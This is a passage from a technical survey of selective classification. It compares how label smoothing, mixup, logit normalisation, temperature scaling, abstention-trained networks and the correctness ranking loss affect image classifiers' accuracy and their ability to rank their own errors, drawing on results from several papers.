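|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.30% | 90.13% | 0.0095 | 73.3% | 84.91% | 0.0891 |
| Mixup | 94.69% | 86.21% | 0.0163 | 75.1% | 84.60% | 0.0874 |
| Label smoothing | 93.86% | 81.41% | 0.0259 | 73.5% | 82.40% | 0.1106 |
| Focal loss | 93.87% | 90.66% | 0.0099 | 73.1% | 84.63% | 0.0897 |
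| $L_p$ penalty | 93.76% | 88.15% | 0.0131 | 70.8% | 82.08% | 0.1224 |

The CIFAR-100 accuracies follow from the difference between AURC and E-AURC, which depends on accuracy alone.

On CIFAR-10, mixup raised the ResNet110's accuracy by 0.4 points but made it worse at failure detection, with AUROC falling by almost four points and AURC rising by about 70%. Label smoothing left the WideResNet's accuracy almost unchanged, at 95.92% compared with 95.91% for standard training, but lowered its AUROC from 93.14% to 83.59%.

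Focal loss did the least harm. Its higher AUROC on the ResNet110 is probably noise, since the baseline's standard deviation over three runs was 0.46 points. In the first version of the audit, the same comparison gave 90.76% for standard training and 90.70% for focal loss. In the other five comparisons of the extended audit, focal loss lowered AUROC by 0.1 to 0.9 points. It also lowered accuracy by up to 0.9 points, though not on the WideResNet with CIFAR-10. The $L_p$ penalty lowered both accuracy and AUROC on all three networks and both datasets.

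On CIFAR-100, mixup raised accuracy by 0.9 to 1.8 points on the three networks and lowered AUROC by less than one point on each. AURC improved slightly on two networks and stayed level on the WideResNet. AUGRC, which penalizes confident errors less steeply than AURC, improves by 5 to 8% on all three when calculated from accuracy and AUROC. A user who wants answers on most CIFAR-100 inputs would therefore be better off with mixup, despite the lower AUROC.

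The CIFAR-10 results also show where mixup damaged the ranking. Mixup slightly lowered FPR95 on all three networks, from 43.3% to 40.7% on the ResNet110, although AUROC fell. FPR95 is measured at a loose threshold that accepts 95% of the correct predictions. Since mixup did no harm at that threshold but reduced the area under the whole curve, the harm must lie at stricter thresholds, among the predictions with the highest confidence. A clinic that relies on the network only for the clearest cases would notice this harm, but one that refers only a few doubtful cases might never notice it.

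Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their standard ResNet-18 (70.20% accuracy) and ResNet-50 (76.14%) detected failures better than versions trained with the calibration methods. Most of the out-of-distribution detection methods they added in 2024 also made failure detection worse.

### Why label smoothing damages the ranking

Zhu and colleagues blame the general lowering of confidence, and they measured a fall in the average confidence of correct predictions during training. This explanation is incomplete, because confidence could fall everywhere without changing the order of the predictions. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) explains why the order changes under label smoothing.

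They trained networks that differed only in $\alpha$, and left out mixup because it changes the labels as well. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet had an error rate of 23.0% with standard training and 22.6% with $\alpha=0.1$, but its AURC rose from 0.0655 to 0.0725. At $\alpha=0.3$ the error rate was 22.7% and AURC was 0.0789. If at most 1% of the answers may be wrong, the standard network can answer for 15.7% of the images, and each smoothed network for less than 0.1%. The same pattern appeared on film reviews, where a small text network's error rate fell from 12.7% to 12.2% with heavy smoothing, while its AURC rose from 0.038 to 0.045.

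Their explanation starts from the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit. Averaged over the possible labels of an input, the gradient of cross-entropy for class $k$ is the predicted probability minus the true one, $p_k - P(k|x)$. Label smoothing replaces the true probability with the smoothed target, which gives $p_k - (1-\alpha)P(k|x) - \alpha/K$. The difference between the two gradients is

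$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{LS}}}{\partial z_k} - \frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial z_k} = \alpha\left(P(k|x) - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its gradient. Where this difference is positive, label smoothing therefore pushes the logit down relative to cross-entropy. The largest logit belongs to the predicted class, and the true probability of that class is the chance that the prediction is right. Writing $P_{\text{error}}$ for the chance that it is wrong, the extra downward push on the largest logit is

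$$\alpha\left(1 - P_{\text{error}} - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

The push is therefore strongest on the predictions most likely to be right. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes makes two predictions, each with 90% confidence, but one has a 95% chance of being right and the other only 40%. At $\alpha=0.2$, the extra push is 0.19 on the reliable prediction and 0.08 on the unreliable one. The reliable prediction loses more confidence and can end up ranked below the other. The extra push grows in proportion to $\alpha$.

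The same thing happens with the fixed labels of a real training set. If the network classifies a training example correctly, label smoothing adds a downward push of $\alpha(1-1/K)$ to its largest logit. If the network misclassifies the example, label smoothing adds a slight upward push of $\alpha/K$ to that logit instead.

This argument assumes that the network fits some inputs better than others. If the network matched its smoothed targets everywhere, predictions with equal confidence would be equally likely to be correct, and the ranking would stay intact. The gradients also describe single training steps and cannot be used to predict how much damage remains when training ends.

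Xia and colleagues therefore looked for the effect in held-out images. They compared correct and wrong predictions that had the same MSP. The largest logits of the two groups were about equal in the standard ResNet-50, but those of the wrong predictions were higher in the network trained with label smoothing, as predicted.

They then mixed the 40,000 ImageNet test photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes, which networks trained on photographs classify poorly. At 10% coverage, each network answered about 9,100 inputs. The standard network got 168 of these wrong, the network with $\alpha=0.1$ got 470 wrong, and the one with $\alpha=0.3$ got 905 wrong. Sketches accounted for 74 of the standard network's errors and 647 of the errors at $\alpha=0.3$. Over all inputs, however, the smoothed network had a slightly lower error rate, 51.9% against 52.6%.

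### Repairing the score after training

If errors have larger top logits than correct predictions with the same MSP, then the logits contain information about errors that MSP discards. A different score can use that information without changing a single prediction. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to fix a broken confidence estimator*, proposed one that divides the largest logit by the norm of the whole logit vector:

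$$g(x) = \frac{\max_k z_k}{\|z\|_p}$$

The value of $p$ is chosen to minimise AURC on labelled images held back from training. The score had been tested on many networks before Xia and colleagues explained why it works on networks trained with label smoothing.

Adding the same positive constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged but lowers the normalised score, as long as the logits are positive. For example, the three-class logits $(6, 3, 1)$ and $(10, 7, 5)$ both give an MSP of 0.95, but their normalised scores at $p=2$ are 0.88 and 0.76. The score is therefore lower for predictions with large top logits, and in a smoothed network those predictions are more often wrong.

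Xia and colleagues subtract the average logit first, which would cancel a shift shared equally by all the logits. But in a network with 1,000 classes, the few largest logits vary far more than the rest, so the average stays near zero and subtracting it preserves the information.

They compared standard training, label smoothing with $\alpha=0.2$, and the same smoothed networks with the new score:

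| Network and data | Error rate, standard | Error rate, smoothed | AURC, standard | AURC, smoothed | AURC, smoothed and normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 23.0% | 22.6% | 0.0655 | 0.0762 | 0.0622 |
| Small vision transformer, ImageNet | 25.9% | 25.0% | 0.0751 | 0.0793 | 0.0720 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 23.0% | 23.6% | 0.0623 | 0.0826 | 0.0694 |
| DeepLabV3+, pixels of street scenes | 5.5% | 5.6% | 0.0049 | 0.0093 | 0.0057 |

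On ImageNet, normalisation gave the smoothed networks a better AURC than standard training, and they kept their gain in accuracy. The smoothed ResNet-50 could answer 22.3% of the images at a 1% error rate, compared with 15.7% for the standard network. On CIFAR-100, normalisation reversed only about two-thirds of the harm to AURC, and smoothing had not improved accuracy, so standard training remained the better choice. Normalisation had no effect on the standard ResNet-50 and made the standard vision transformer slightly worse. This fits the explanation that, without smoothing, the top logit adds no information about errors beyond MSP.

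Cattelan and Silva set out to explain why some much stronger networks were very poor at detecting their own mistakes. They report that Galil and colleagues compared 523 ImageNet classifiers and found this problem in some of the most accurate ones, which suggested a trade-off between accuracy and good confidence estimates. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large network from 2021, was one of the worst.

Cattelan and Silva tuned the scores of 84 such classifiers on 5,000 images and tested them on 45,000 others. They measured normalised E-AURC, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is no better than chance. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, the normalised logit score cut normalised E-AURC from 0.44 to 0.17. VGG16, an older and less accurate network, already scored 0.18 with plain MSP, and normalisation made that slightly worse. Cattelan and Silva recommend going back to MSP in such cases.

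With that rule, 58 of the 84 networks improved noticeably and none got worse on the tuning images. Afterwards, ranking the networks by accuracy gave almost the same order as ranking them by AURC, so the apparent trade-off had largely disappeared. Fewer than 500 labelled images were enough to choose $p$ on ImageNet, and the benefit carried over to corrupted images. On the most heavily corrupted ones, a ResNet-50 tuned only on clean images could answer 15.7% of inputs at its normal accuracy of 80.9%, compared with 9.1% under MSP.

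According to Xia and colleagues, many of the networks that did badly in these comparisons were trained with label smoothing. Smoothing is therefore a likely cause of the puzzle, but this isn't proven because the training recipes differ in many other ways. The role of mixup is less certain because the 84 networks do not isolate its effect, so it is unclear how much of the damage in the audit the same repair would undo.

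The repair also changes how to read the audit's figures for label smoothing. The AUROC of 81.41% was measured on a smoothed network using MSP as the confidence score, and a better confidence score computed from the same logits might recover much of the loss. A fair comparison of training methods would tune the confidence score for each method, as Cattelan and Silva advise.

### Does temperature scaling help?

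Temperature scaling does not change base accuracy, but researchers disagree on whether it improves failure detection. Zhu and colleagues concluded that it does not. When they fitted the temperature on validation images, AUROC fell by between 0.2 and 1.8 points for all three networks on both datasets. Fitting it on the test images, which is impossible in practice, raised AUROC by at most 0.24 points. Cattelan and Silva report that Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling sometimes helps.

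Both findings can be right, because the effect depends on the network and on the purpose for which the constant is tuned. The usual procedure picks the temperature that makes the held-out labels most probable, which serves calibration. Cattelan and Silva also tried picking the one with the lowest AURC. Their results on the 0-to-1 scale were:

| Confidence score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
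| MSP | 0.441 | 0.184 |
| MSP, temperature tuned for calibration | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| MSP, temperature tuned for AURC | 0.202 | 0.184 |
| Gap between the two largest logits | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Largest logit after normalisation | 0.170 | 0.202 |

Like the networks in the audit, VGG16 gains little from any temperature. EfficientNet-V2-XL gains even from the usual procedure, and tuning the temperature for ranking more than doubles that gain. The gap between the two largest logits does about as well on EfficientNet-V2-XL without any tuning, but it does worse than MSP on VGG16.

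The temperature that gives the best confidence ranking may not give the best calibration. Cattelan and Silva found that the networks with the most room for improvement had moderate, widely spread confidences, and that tuning the temperature for AURC moved these towards 1. Calibrating an overconfident network requires lowering its confidences. A system that needs both good ranking and good calibration can use one temperature to decide which inputs to reject and another to report probabilities.

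## Classifiers trained to abstain

SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training give the network an extra output for abstaining and train it along with the classifier, whereas the methods in the previous section lower confidence during training and leave rejection for later. In most tests, their full-coverage error was about equal to an ordinary classifier's or slightly lower, even though all three let the network learn less from hard examples, which could easily make it less accurate when it must classify every input. The extra output often ranks predictions worse than the MSP of the same network.

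### SelectiveNet and its three heads

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, compare the problem to an exam in which students answer any five of ten questions, each on a different topic. A student who knows this can study only the five easiest topics. Similarly, they train a network for one target coverage $c$, chosen in advance.

The network's shared layers feed three small output layers, or heads. The prediction head $f$ gives class probabilities, the selection head $g$ gives a number between 0 and 1, and the auxiliary head $h$ gives class probabilities a second time. With $\ell$ for cross-entropy and $\phi$ for the average of $g$ over $n$ training examples, the loss is

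$$L = \alpha\left[\frac{\frac1n\sum_i \ell(f(x_i),y_i)\,g(x_i)}{\phi} + \lambda\max(0,\,c-\phi)^2\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\frac1n\sum_i \ell(h(x_i),y_i)$$

The fraction is an average loss that gives little weight to examples with a low $g$. The term with $\lambda$ penalises coverage below the target. Suppose two examples have losses of 0.1 and 2.0. Lowering $g$ on the second from 1 to 0.1 cuts the weighted average from 1.05 to 0.27. With a target coverage of 50%, this incurs no penalty because the coverage $\phi$ is still 0.55.

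The part of the loss in square brackets barely penalizes the network for misclassifying a rejected example. The auxiliary head compensates by training on every example with the ordinary loss, so the shared layers keep learning from the examples that the selection head rejects. Geifman and El-Yaniv explain that without this head, the network would concentrate on a fraction $c$ of the training set before it had learned accurate basic features, and would overfit to the wrong examples. But the auxiliary head is not used after training. Predictions come from $f$, which has learned little from rejected examples, so the auxiliary head protects base accuracy only indirectly.

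The network does seem to specialise. In a SelectiveNet trained on CIFAR-10 for 70% coverage, the internal features of rejected images from different classes were mixed together, while an ordinary network kept them fairly well apart. Geifman and El-Yaniv suggest that this frees capacity for the images the network accepts. They also adjusted each trained network's threshold to test it at other coverages. The network trained for 70% coverage had an error rate of 0.32% at 70% and 2.65% at 90%, while the one trained for 90% had error rates of 0.51% and 2.43%. Specialising for lower coverage therefore slightly reduced accuracy at 90%, the highest coverage in the experiment. Their tables list the same error rate for every method at full coverage, so they don't show whether SelectiveNet lost base accuracy.

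### Deep Gamblers and the price of a bet

SelectiveNet needs a separate network for each target coverage. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, wanted one network that works at any coverage, and took their loss from the theory of betting on horse races. A gambler stakes a share $p_k$ of their money on each horse $k$ and keeps the remaining share $r$. If horse $y$ wins, every unit staked on it pays back $o$ units, so the gambler ends up with $o\,p_y + r$. For a classifier, the horses are the $m$ classes and $r$ is the probability of an extra abstention class. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the final wealth, apart from a constant:

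$$L = -\log\left(p_y + \frac{r}{o}\right)$$

The payoff $o$ has to lie between 1 and $m$. The gambler should bet nothing if $o$ is below 1, because even a winning bet loses money, and should bet everything if $o$ is above $m$, because an equal bet on every horse makes a sure profit.

Take a hard training image on which only a fifth of the money staked is on the correct class. The loss then depends on how much the network keeps back:

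| Share kept back | Probability of the correct class | Loss at $o=2$ | Loss at $o=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Half | 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.70 |
| All | 0 | 0.69 | 1.79 |

Abstaining is worthwhile when the correct class has less than $1/o$ of the money staked, where $o$ is the payoff. If the correct class has a third of the money, for example, abstaining is worthwhile at a payoff of 2 but not at 6.

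The payoff also changes how much the network learns from each image. Training raises the correct class's logit in proportion to $p_y(1/S-1)$, where $S=p_y+r/o$. On a hard image, where an ordinary classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.2, this factor is 0.80. If the network instead keeps half the money and bets 20% of the rest on the correct class, the factor is 0.45 at a payoff of 6 and 0.19 at a payoff of 2. It falls to zero if the network keeps everything. On an easy image, where the network keeps 10% of the money and bets 90% of the rest on the correct class, the factor at a payoff of 2 is 0.13, against 0.10 for an ordinary classifier. A low payoff therefore shifts learning from hard images to easy ones. Liu and colleagues believe that this is why many of their networks were more accurate than ordinary ones.

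Networks trained this way can also learn to abstain on everything, as happened on CIFAR-10 with payoffs below 6.3. At the start of training on ten classes, the correct class has about a tenth of the stakes, so abstaining gives a higher return than betting at any payoff below 10. Liu and colleagues avoided this failure by training with cross-entropy for the first 100 epochs. With payoffs close to 1, the networks still failed to reach a low training error, and their error at full coverage rose. With large payoffs, the abstention scores became too small to be useful at low coverage. They therefore describe the choice of payoff as a trade-off between total error and error at low coverage.

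The loss has another weakness, which shows up at its minimum. Suppose the likeliest class has a true probability $q$ and the other classes share the rest evenly. If $q$ exceeds $1/o$, the best share to keep back is

$$r = \frac{o\,(1-q)}{o-1}$$

At a payoff of 2.2, that is 18% of the money for $q=0.9$ and 73% for $q=0.6$, so the abstention score ranks the two inputs correctly. But if an image is 60% likely to be a cat and 40% likely to be a dog, the best share to keep is zero, because betting half the money on each animal would return 1.1 times the stake whichever is right. The abstention score would treat this image as safe, while the MSP of 0.6 would flag it. MSP fails to distinguish the two values of $q$ when the other classes share the remaining probability evenly. The optimal bet is then on the top class alone, so the MSP over the ordinary classes is 100% for both. Real networks don't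 reach the minimum, so experiments are needed to determine which score is better.

### Self-Adaptive Training

A fixed payoff contains no information about which examples are hard. Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, get that information from the network's own predictions during training. Their method was originally meant for datasets with many wrong labels. Each training example has a target $t$, which starts at 1 for the labelled class and then follows a moving average of the probability $p_y$ that the network gives that label:

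$$t \leftarrow \alpha\,t + (1-\alpha)\,p_y, \qquad L = -\bigl[\,t\log p_y + (1-t)\log r\,\bigr]$$

As in Deep Gamblers, $r$ is the probability of an abstention class. While the target $t$ is 1, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. Huang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.99 in their abstention experiments, so if the network keeps giving a label a probability of only 20%, $t$ falls to 0.49 after 100 updates, and about half the weight of the loss then rewards abstaining. For a given $t$, the loss is lowest at $p_y=t$ and $r=1-t$, so later training doesn't force the network to memorise an example it failed to learn early on. Many versions use only the original labels for a set number of epochs, which, as Rabanser explains, lets the network learn the ordinary task first. Huang and colleagues used no such delay in their abstention experiments.

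All three papers used the same kind of network, a VGG-16 adapted to small images. On CIFAR-10 they reported these error rates, in percent:

| Coverage | Ordinary training, MSP | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers, $o=2.2$ | Self-Adaptive Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79 | – | 6.12 | 6.05 |
| 95% | 4.55 | 4.16 | 3.49 | 3.37 |
| 90% | 2.89 | 2.43 | 2.19 | 1.93 |
| 80% | 1.05 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
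| 70% | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training already have lower error at full coverage, so their lower error at 80% or 90% coverage is little evidence that their abstention scores are better. The same holds for photographs of cats and dogs, where their error at full coverage was 2.93% and 3.01%, against 3.58% for ordinary training. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, Deep Gamblers had about the same error as ordinary training at full coverage (3.24% against 3.21%) but lower error at 80% coverage (0.51% against 0.61%), so its abstention score may have helped there.

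Both later papers copied the results for ordinary training from Geifman and El-Yaniv, so differences in code could explain part of the gain. Liu and colleagues say they also saw the gain when they compared against ordinary networks trained with their own software.

### Replacing the learned score with MSP

In *Towards Better Selective Classification*, first posted in 2022, Feng, Ahmed and colleagues retrained all the classifiers they compared, including the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, they confirmed that Self-Adaptive Training (5.91%) and Deep Gamblers (6.08%) had lower full-coverage error than ordinary training (6.61%). The difference between SelectiveNet (6.47%) and ordinary training was within the noise.

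They considered CIFAR-10 too easy to separate the methods, because error rates at 80% coverage are already around 1% or less. They therefore added harder datasets: Food101 (101 kinds of dishes), StanfordCars (196 types of car), the full ImageNet, and subsets of ImageNet with 25 to 175 classes. They then discarded each trained network's selection head or abstention class and ranked the same predictions by MSP over the ordinary classes.

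The error rates below, in percent, are for a ResNet34 on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The number before each slash is for the method's own score, and the number after it is for MSP.

| Coverage | Ordinary training, MSP | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-Adaptive Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.32 | 13.77 | 13.49 | 13.58 |
| 90% | 8.96 | 9.44 / 7.89 | 8.42 / 8.11 | 8.80 / 8.04 |
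| 80% | 4.99 | 6.00 / 4.47 | 5.21 / 4.52 | 5.20 / 4.46 |
| 70% | 2.83 | 3.38 / 2.21 | 3.30 / 2.58 | 2.71 / 2.33 |
| 50% | 1.08 | 1.05 / 0.85 | 1.55 / 1.31 | 1.18 / 0.88 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 1.04 / 0.64 | 1.09 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 0.59 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 99.00 / 99.00 | 0.80 / 0.53 | 0.32 / 0.12 |

At 80% coverage, all three methods do worse than the ordinary classifier when they use their own scores, but better when they use MSP. Switching to MSP also improved Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training on every ImageNet subset tested at 70% coverage.

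Feng and colleagues trained a new SelectiveNet for each coverage, so its 13.77% error at 100% coverage comes from a network whose selection head had to accept every input. That figure doesn't measure how a network trained for 50% coverage would do on all inputs. At a target coverage of 10%, the error was 99%, no better than guessing among 100 classes, and at 20% it was almost 50%. Using MSP did not fix either network, so the classifier itself had failed. Feng and colleagues suspect that such low targets let the network ignore most of the training data with little penalty. This is the clearest case of training to abstain destroying accuracy, and the auxiliary head didn't prevent it.

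### Was it the classifier or the selector?

Feng and colleagues attribute these methods' good results to the classifiers and conclude that the learned selectors made the results worse. This conclusion can be checked on ImageNet100 by using the error rate at 80% coverage to calculate the share of each network's errors that the system accepts. That share is 28% for the ordinary network. For the Deep Gamblers network, it is 31% with the network's own score and 27% with MSP. For Self-Adaptive Training, the corresponding shares are 31% and 26%. MSP therefore ranks predictions about equally well in all three networks, and most of the remaining advantage comes from making fewer errors overall.

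That supports the conclusion for high coverage, but accuracy improves by only 0.5 to 0.8 points over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for Deep Gamblers. At low coverage, training to abstain brings no benefit on this dataset. With MSP at 30% coverage, the ordinary network and Self-Adaptive Training both make about nine errors on 1,500 accepted images, and Deep Gamblers makes more.

MSP is usually better, but on CIFAR-10 at 70% coverage, the Deep Gamblers network had an error rate of 0.30% with its own score and 0.43% with MSP (21 errors against 30). Feng and colleagues list a standard deviation of zero for both rates, so the figures probably come from a single run and the difference could be chance. Liu and colleagues had argued in 2019 that the abstention score was not the core of their method. They thought the loss led to better internal features, and on handwritten digits they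 found that MSP rejected almost the same images as the abstention class.

Learned selectors probably do worse because they learn from the training set, on which the classifier makes few errors late in training. Feng and colleagues found that SelectiveNet rejected some test images even though its classifier was confident and correct, and accepted others even though the classifier was unsure and wrong.

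Feng and colleagues also proposed adding $\beta$ times the entropy of the predicted probabilities to the loss, with $\beta$ between 0.001 and 0.01. Minimising entropy makes predictions more confident, the opposite of what label smoothing does. The idea comes from semi-supervised learning, where it helps a network learn from unlabelled examples, which Feng and colleagues liken to the hard examples that abstention training gives little weight. With Self-Adaptive Training and MSP, entropy minimisation lowered the error on ImageNet100 from 2.33% to 1.81% at 70% coverage and from 13.58% to 13.18% at full coverage.

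The largest change was on StanfordCars, where full-coverage error fell from 37.7% to 32.5%, though with standard deviations of 1.1 and 2.3 points. On Food101 the term made almost no difference at either coverage. It never raised the average full-coverage error in these tests. However, Feng and colleagues combined it only with Self-Adaptive Training, so an ordinary classifier might gain just as much from it.

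### Larger comparisons and a 2026 replication

Most of this evidence comes from a few image datasets. In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) compared 18 methods on 44 datasets, 20 of images and 24 of tabular data, at target coverages from 70% to 99%. They divided each error rate by the error rate of always guessing the most common class, so that they could average results across easy and hard datasets.

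An ensemble of ten ordinary networks with averaged MSP always ranked first, and a single ordinary network with MSP had the second-best average error. But most differences were not statistically significant, and at every coverage at least nine methods were statistically indistinguishable from the ensemble. Deep Gamblers and SelectiveNet with its own score were each significantly worse than the best methods at least once. SelectiveNet with MSP was never significantly worse, which agrees with Feng and colleagues, and neither was Self-Adaptive Training with either score.

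Deep Gamblers did worst on tasks with two classes. At 99% coverage, where the network answers almost everything, its average relative error was 0.615, compared with 0.488 for the ordinary network, so abstention training clearly reduced base accuracy on these tasks. The payoff is a plausible cause, because it must be below 2 when there are two classes. A network that starts out by guessing has only half its stakes on the correct class, so abstaining gives a better return than guessing from the start at every permitted payoff. On cats and dogs, the one two-class task in their main comparison, Liu and colleagues had to begin training with cross-entropy for every payoff they tried.

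Pugnana and colleagues also looked at seven two-class datasets with a rare class. At 70% coverage, the rare class's share of the accepted inputs fell to 38% of its normal level with SelectiveNet and 41% with Deep Gamblers, the two worst results. Most other methods also reduced its share, but by less. If the rare class is a disease, the system would mostly answer for healthy people and leave the sick to the doctor, which may or may not suit the hospital.

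The benchmark used one type of network per dataset and a single training run per method, so its significance tests don't cover the variation between runs. Rabanser and Papernot independently support its result for ensembles. The small network they trained to predict errors also found information that was missing from the confidence of Self-Adaptive Training, and ensembles were the only method for which it consistently found no such information.

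Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, retrained SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers on three image datasets. On ImageNet-100, SelectiveNet had a full-coverage error of 21.1% and Deep Gamblers 20.8%, both slightly lower than an ordinary classifier's 21.8%. On CIFAR-100, it is unclear whether Deep Gamblers had a higher or lower error than the ordinary classifier's 22.3%, because one table lists its error as 21.7% and another as 22.4%.

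The switch to MSP made a much larger difference than in the earlier experiments. At 50% coverage on CIFAR-100, it cut SelectiveNet's error from 10.4% to 4.2% and Deep Gamblers' from 13.5% to 4.4%. On ImageNet-100, Deep Gamblers' abstention score was almost useless, with an error of 18.9% at 50% coverage, only slightly below the error on all images. On StanfordCars, the switch barely changed SelectiveNet's error, and slightly increased it at a few coverages.

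Mishra and colleagues then tried to repair the selection head. Their SYNC loss adds a penalty to SelectiveNet's loss for the squared difference between $g(x)$ and the MSP, or a power of it, so the head learns from the classifier's confidence as well as its training errors. Full-coverage error on ImageNet-100 fell to 20.2%. At 50% coverage, the repaired head had an error of 3.3%, while MSP had 5.6% on the same network and 4.5% on a plain SelectiveNet. A learned selector can therefore beat MSP, contrary to what Feng and colleagues' results suggested. The repaired head lost this advantage at the lowest coverages. At 10%, its error was 0.9%, compared with 0.2% for MSP on the plain SelectiveNet. Mishra and colleagues report the ordinary classifier's error only at full coverage, so it is unclear whether the repaired head would also beat the MSP of a network not trained to abstain.

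## The correctness ranking loss

Late in training, learned selectors have too few training errors to learn from. The correctness ranking loss, or CRL, also uses the errors that the network made earlier. *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2020) proposed it as an extra term in the ordinary loss. It requires no new output and almost no extra computation. CRL compares training images in pairs and penalises the network if its confidence in the two doesn't match how often it has classified each correctly so far. It improved the ranking of predictions in most tests, but it raised accuracy on some datasets and lowered it on others.

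### How the loss works

The network sees each training image once per epoch. Let $c_i$ be the share of epochs so far in which it classified image $i$ correctly, and let $\kappa_i$ be its current confidence, usually the MSP. The loss for a pair of images is

$$L_{\text{CR}}(i,j)=\max\bigl(0,\;|c_i-c_j|-g\,(\kappa_i-\kappa_j)\bigr)$$

where $g$ is 1 if image $i$ has the better record, $-1$ if image $j$ does, and 0 if their records are equal. The loss is zero only if the image with the better record has the higher confidence, by at least the difference between the two records.

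Suppose that over 100 epochs the network has classified a clear photograph of a ship correctly 95 times and a photograph of a half-hidden ship correctly 60 times. Its current confidences are 0.99 and 0.90. They are in the right order, but they differ by only 0.09, while the fractions of correct classifications differ by 0.35, so the loss is 0.26. The loss would be zero if confidence in the half-hidden ship fell to 0.64, and 0.44 if the two confidences were swapped.

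The total loss is

$$L=\sum_i L_{\text{CE}}(i)+\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}L_{\text{CR}}(i,j)$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy. Moon and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 without tuning it. Comparing every possible pair would take too long, so they pair each image in a batch with the next one, and the last with the first.

Confidence can't exceed 1, even for an image with a perfect record. When such an image is paired with one whose record is 0.60, the loss is zero only if confidence in the second image is 0.60 or less. CRL therefore limits confidence in hard images and lets confidence in easy ones approach 1. Label smoothing does almost the opposite, because it most strongly penalizes confidence in the predictions most likely to be right.

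The records also allow CRL to work when the network makes no errors at the end of training. If the network misclassifies an image for the first 60 epochs and gets it right for the next 240, the image finishes with a record of 0.80. Many images can therefore have different records even when training accuracy reaches 100%. Most images have nearly perfect records, however, so most pairs contribute little to the loss.

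Moon and colleagues assume that a network is likely to fail on images with poor records. They cite earlier findings that networks learn easy images first and repeatedly forget hard ones. In CIFAR-10, the images with the best records showed whole objects against clear backgrounds, while those with the worst showed parts of objects or clutter. Moon and colleagues concede that the record is not a proper estimate of a probability, because the results of successive epochs aren't independent.

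Cross-entropy and the ranking term conflict on a hard image that the network now classifies correctly. Cross-entropy pushes the probability $p$ of the correct class up with a slope of $1/p$. The ranking term can push it down with a slope of at most 2 when $\lambda=1$, because each image belongs to two pairs. Cross-entropy is therefore stronger whenever $p$ is below 0.5, which is always true when another class has a higher probability, so the two terms can't balance at a point where the image is misclassified. Any drop in accuracy must come indirectly, through the weights that all images share or because the network learns less from hard images.

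### Accuracy in the original experiments

Moon and colleagues trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The accuracies below are means and standard deviations over five runs.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, CRL | AURC, standard | AURC, CRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 93.74 ± 0.14% | 93.82 ± 0.18% | 0.0071 | 0.0068 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 94.11 ± 0.20% | 94.00 ± 0.12% | 0.0091 | 0.0060 |
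| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 94.87 ± 0.23% | 94.71 ± 0.09% | 0.0052 | 0.0049 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 73.49 ± 0.34% | 74.06 ± 0.18% | 0.0773 | 0.0718 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 72.85 ± 0.30% | 74.16 ± 0.32% | 0.0872 | 0.0736 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 75.39 ± 0.29% | 76.82 ± 0.26% | 0.0718 | 0.0618 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 96.20 ± 0.10% | 96.55 ± 0.07% | 0.0060 | 0.0045 |
| SVHN, ResNet110 | 96.45 ± 0.06% | 96.81 ± 0.09% | 0.0080 | 0.0043 |
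| SVHN, DenseNet | 96.40 ± 0.08% | 96.61 ± 0.12% | 0.0077 | 0.0045 |

They conclude that CRL improves both accuracy and confidence. AURC improved in all nine comparisons, and accuracy clearly rose on CIFAR-100 and SVHN. On CIFAR-10, two of the three networks became slightly less accurate, though all three changes are small enough to be due to chance.

Moon and colleagues also tried negative entropy and the margin between the two highest class probabilities as measures of confidence in the loss. For ResNet110 and DenseNet, the entropy version raised accuracy by about 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 points on CIFAR-100. The margin version lowered it by 0.3 to 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and raised it by 1.7 to 1.8 points on CIFAR-100. MSP came between them on both datasets, so the three versions ranked in opposite orders on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. VGG-16 didn't follow this pattern.

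With $\lambda=1$, ensembles that averaged five CRL networks were also 0.4 to 0.7 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than ensembles of five ordinary networks, and their AURC was worse. Moon and colleagues suspect that strong regularisation made the five networks too similar for averaging to help much. Halving $\lambda$ brought accuracy back to within about 0.1 points of the ordinary ensembles. Moon and colleagues report only one ensemble for each setting, so the size of the difference in accuracy is uncertain.

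### Later reruns

Zhu and colleagues used the published CRL code to retrain classifiers for their 2024 audit, with three runs per setting. They added the Tiny-ImageNet dataset, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, CRL | Change in points | AUROC, standard | AUROC, CRL |
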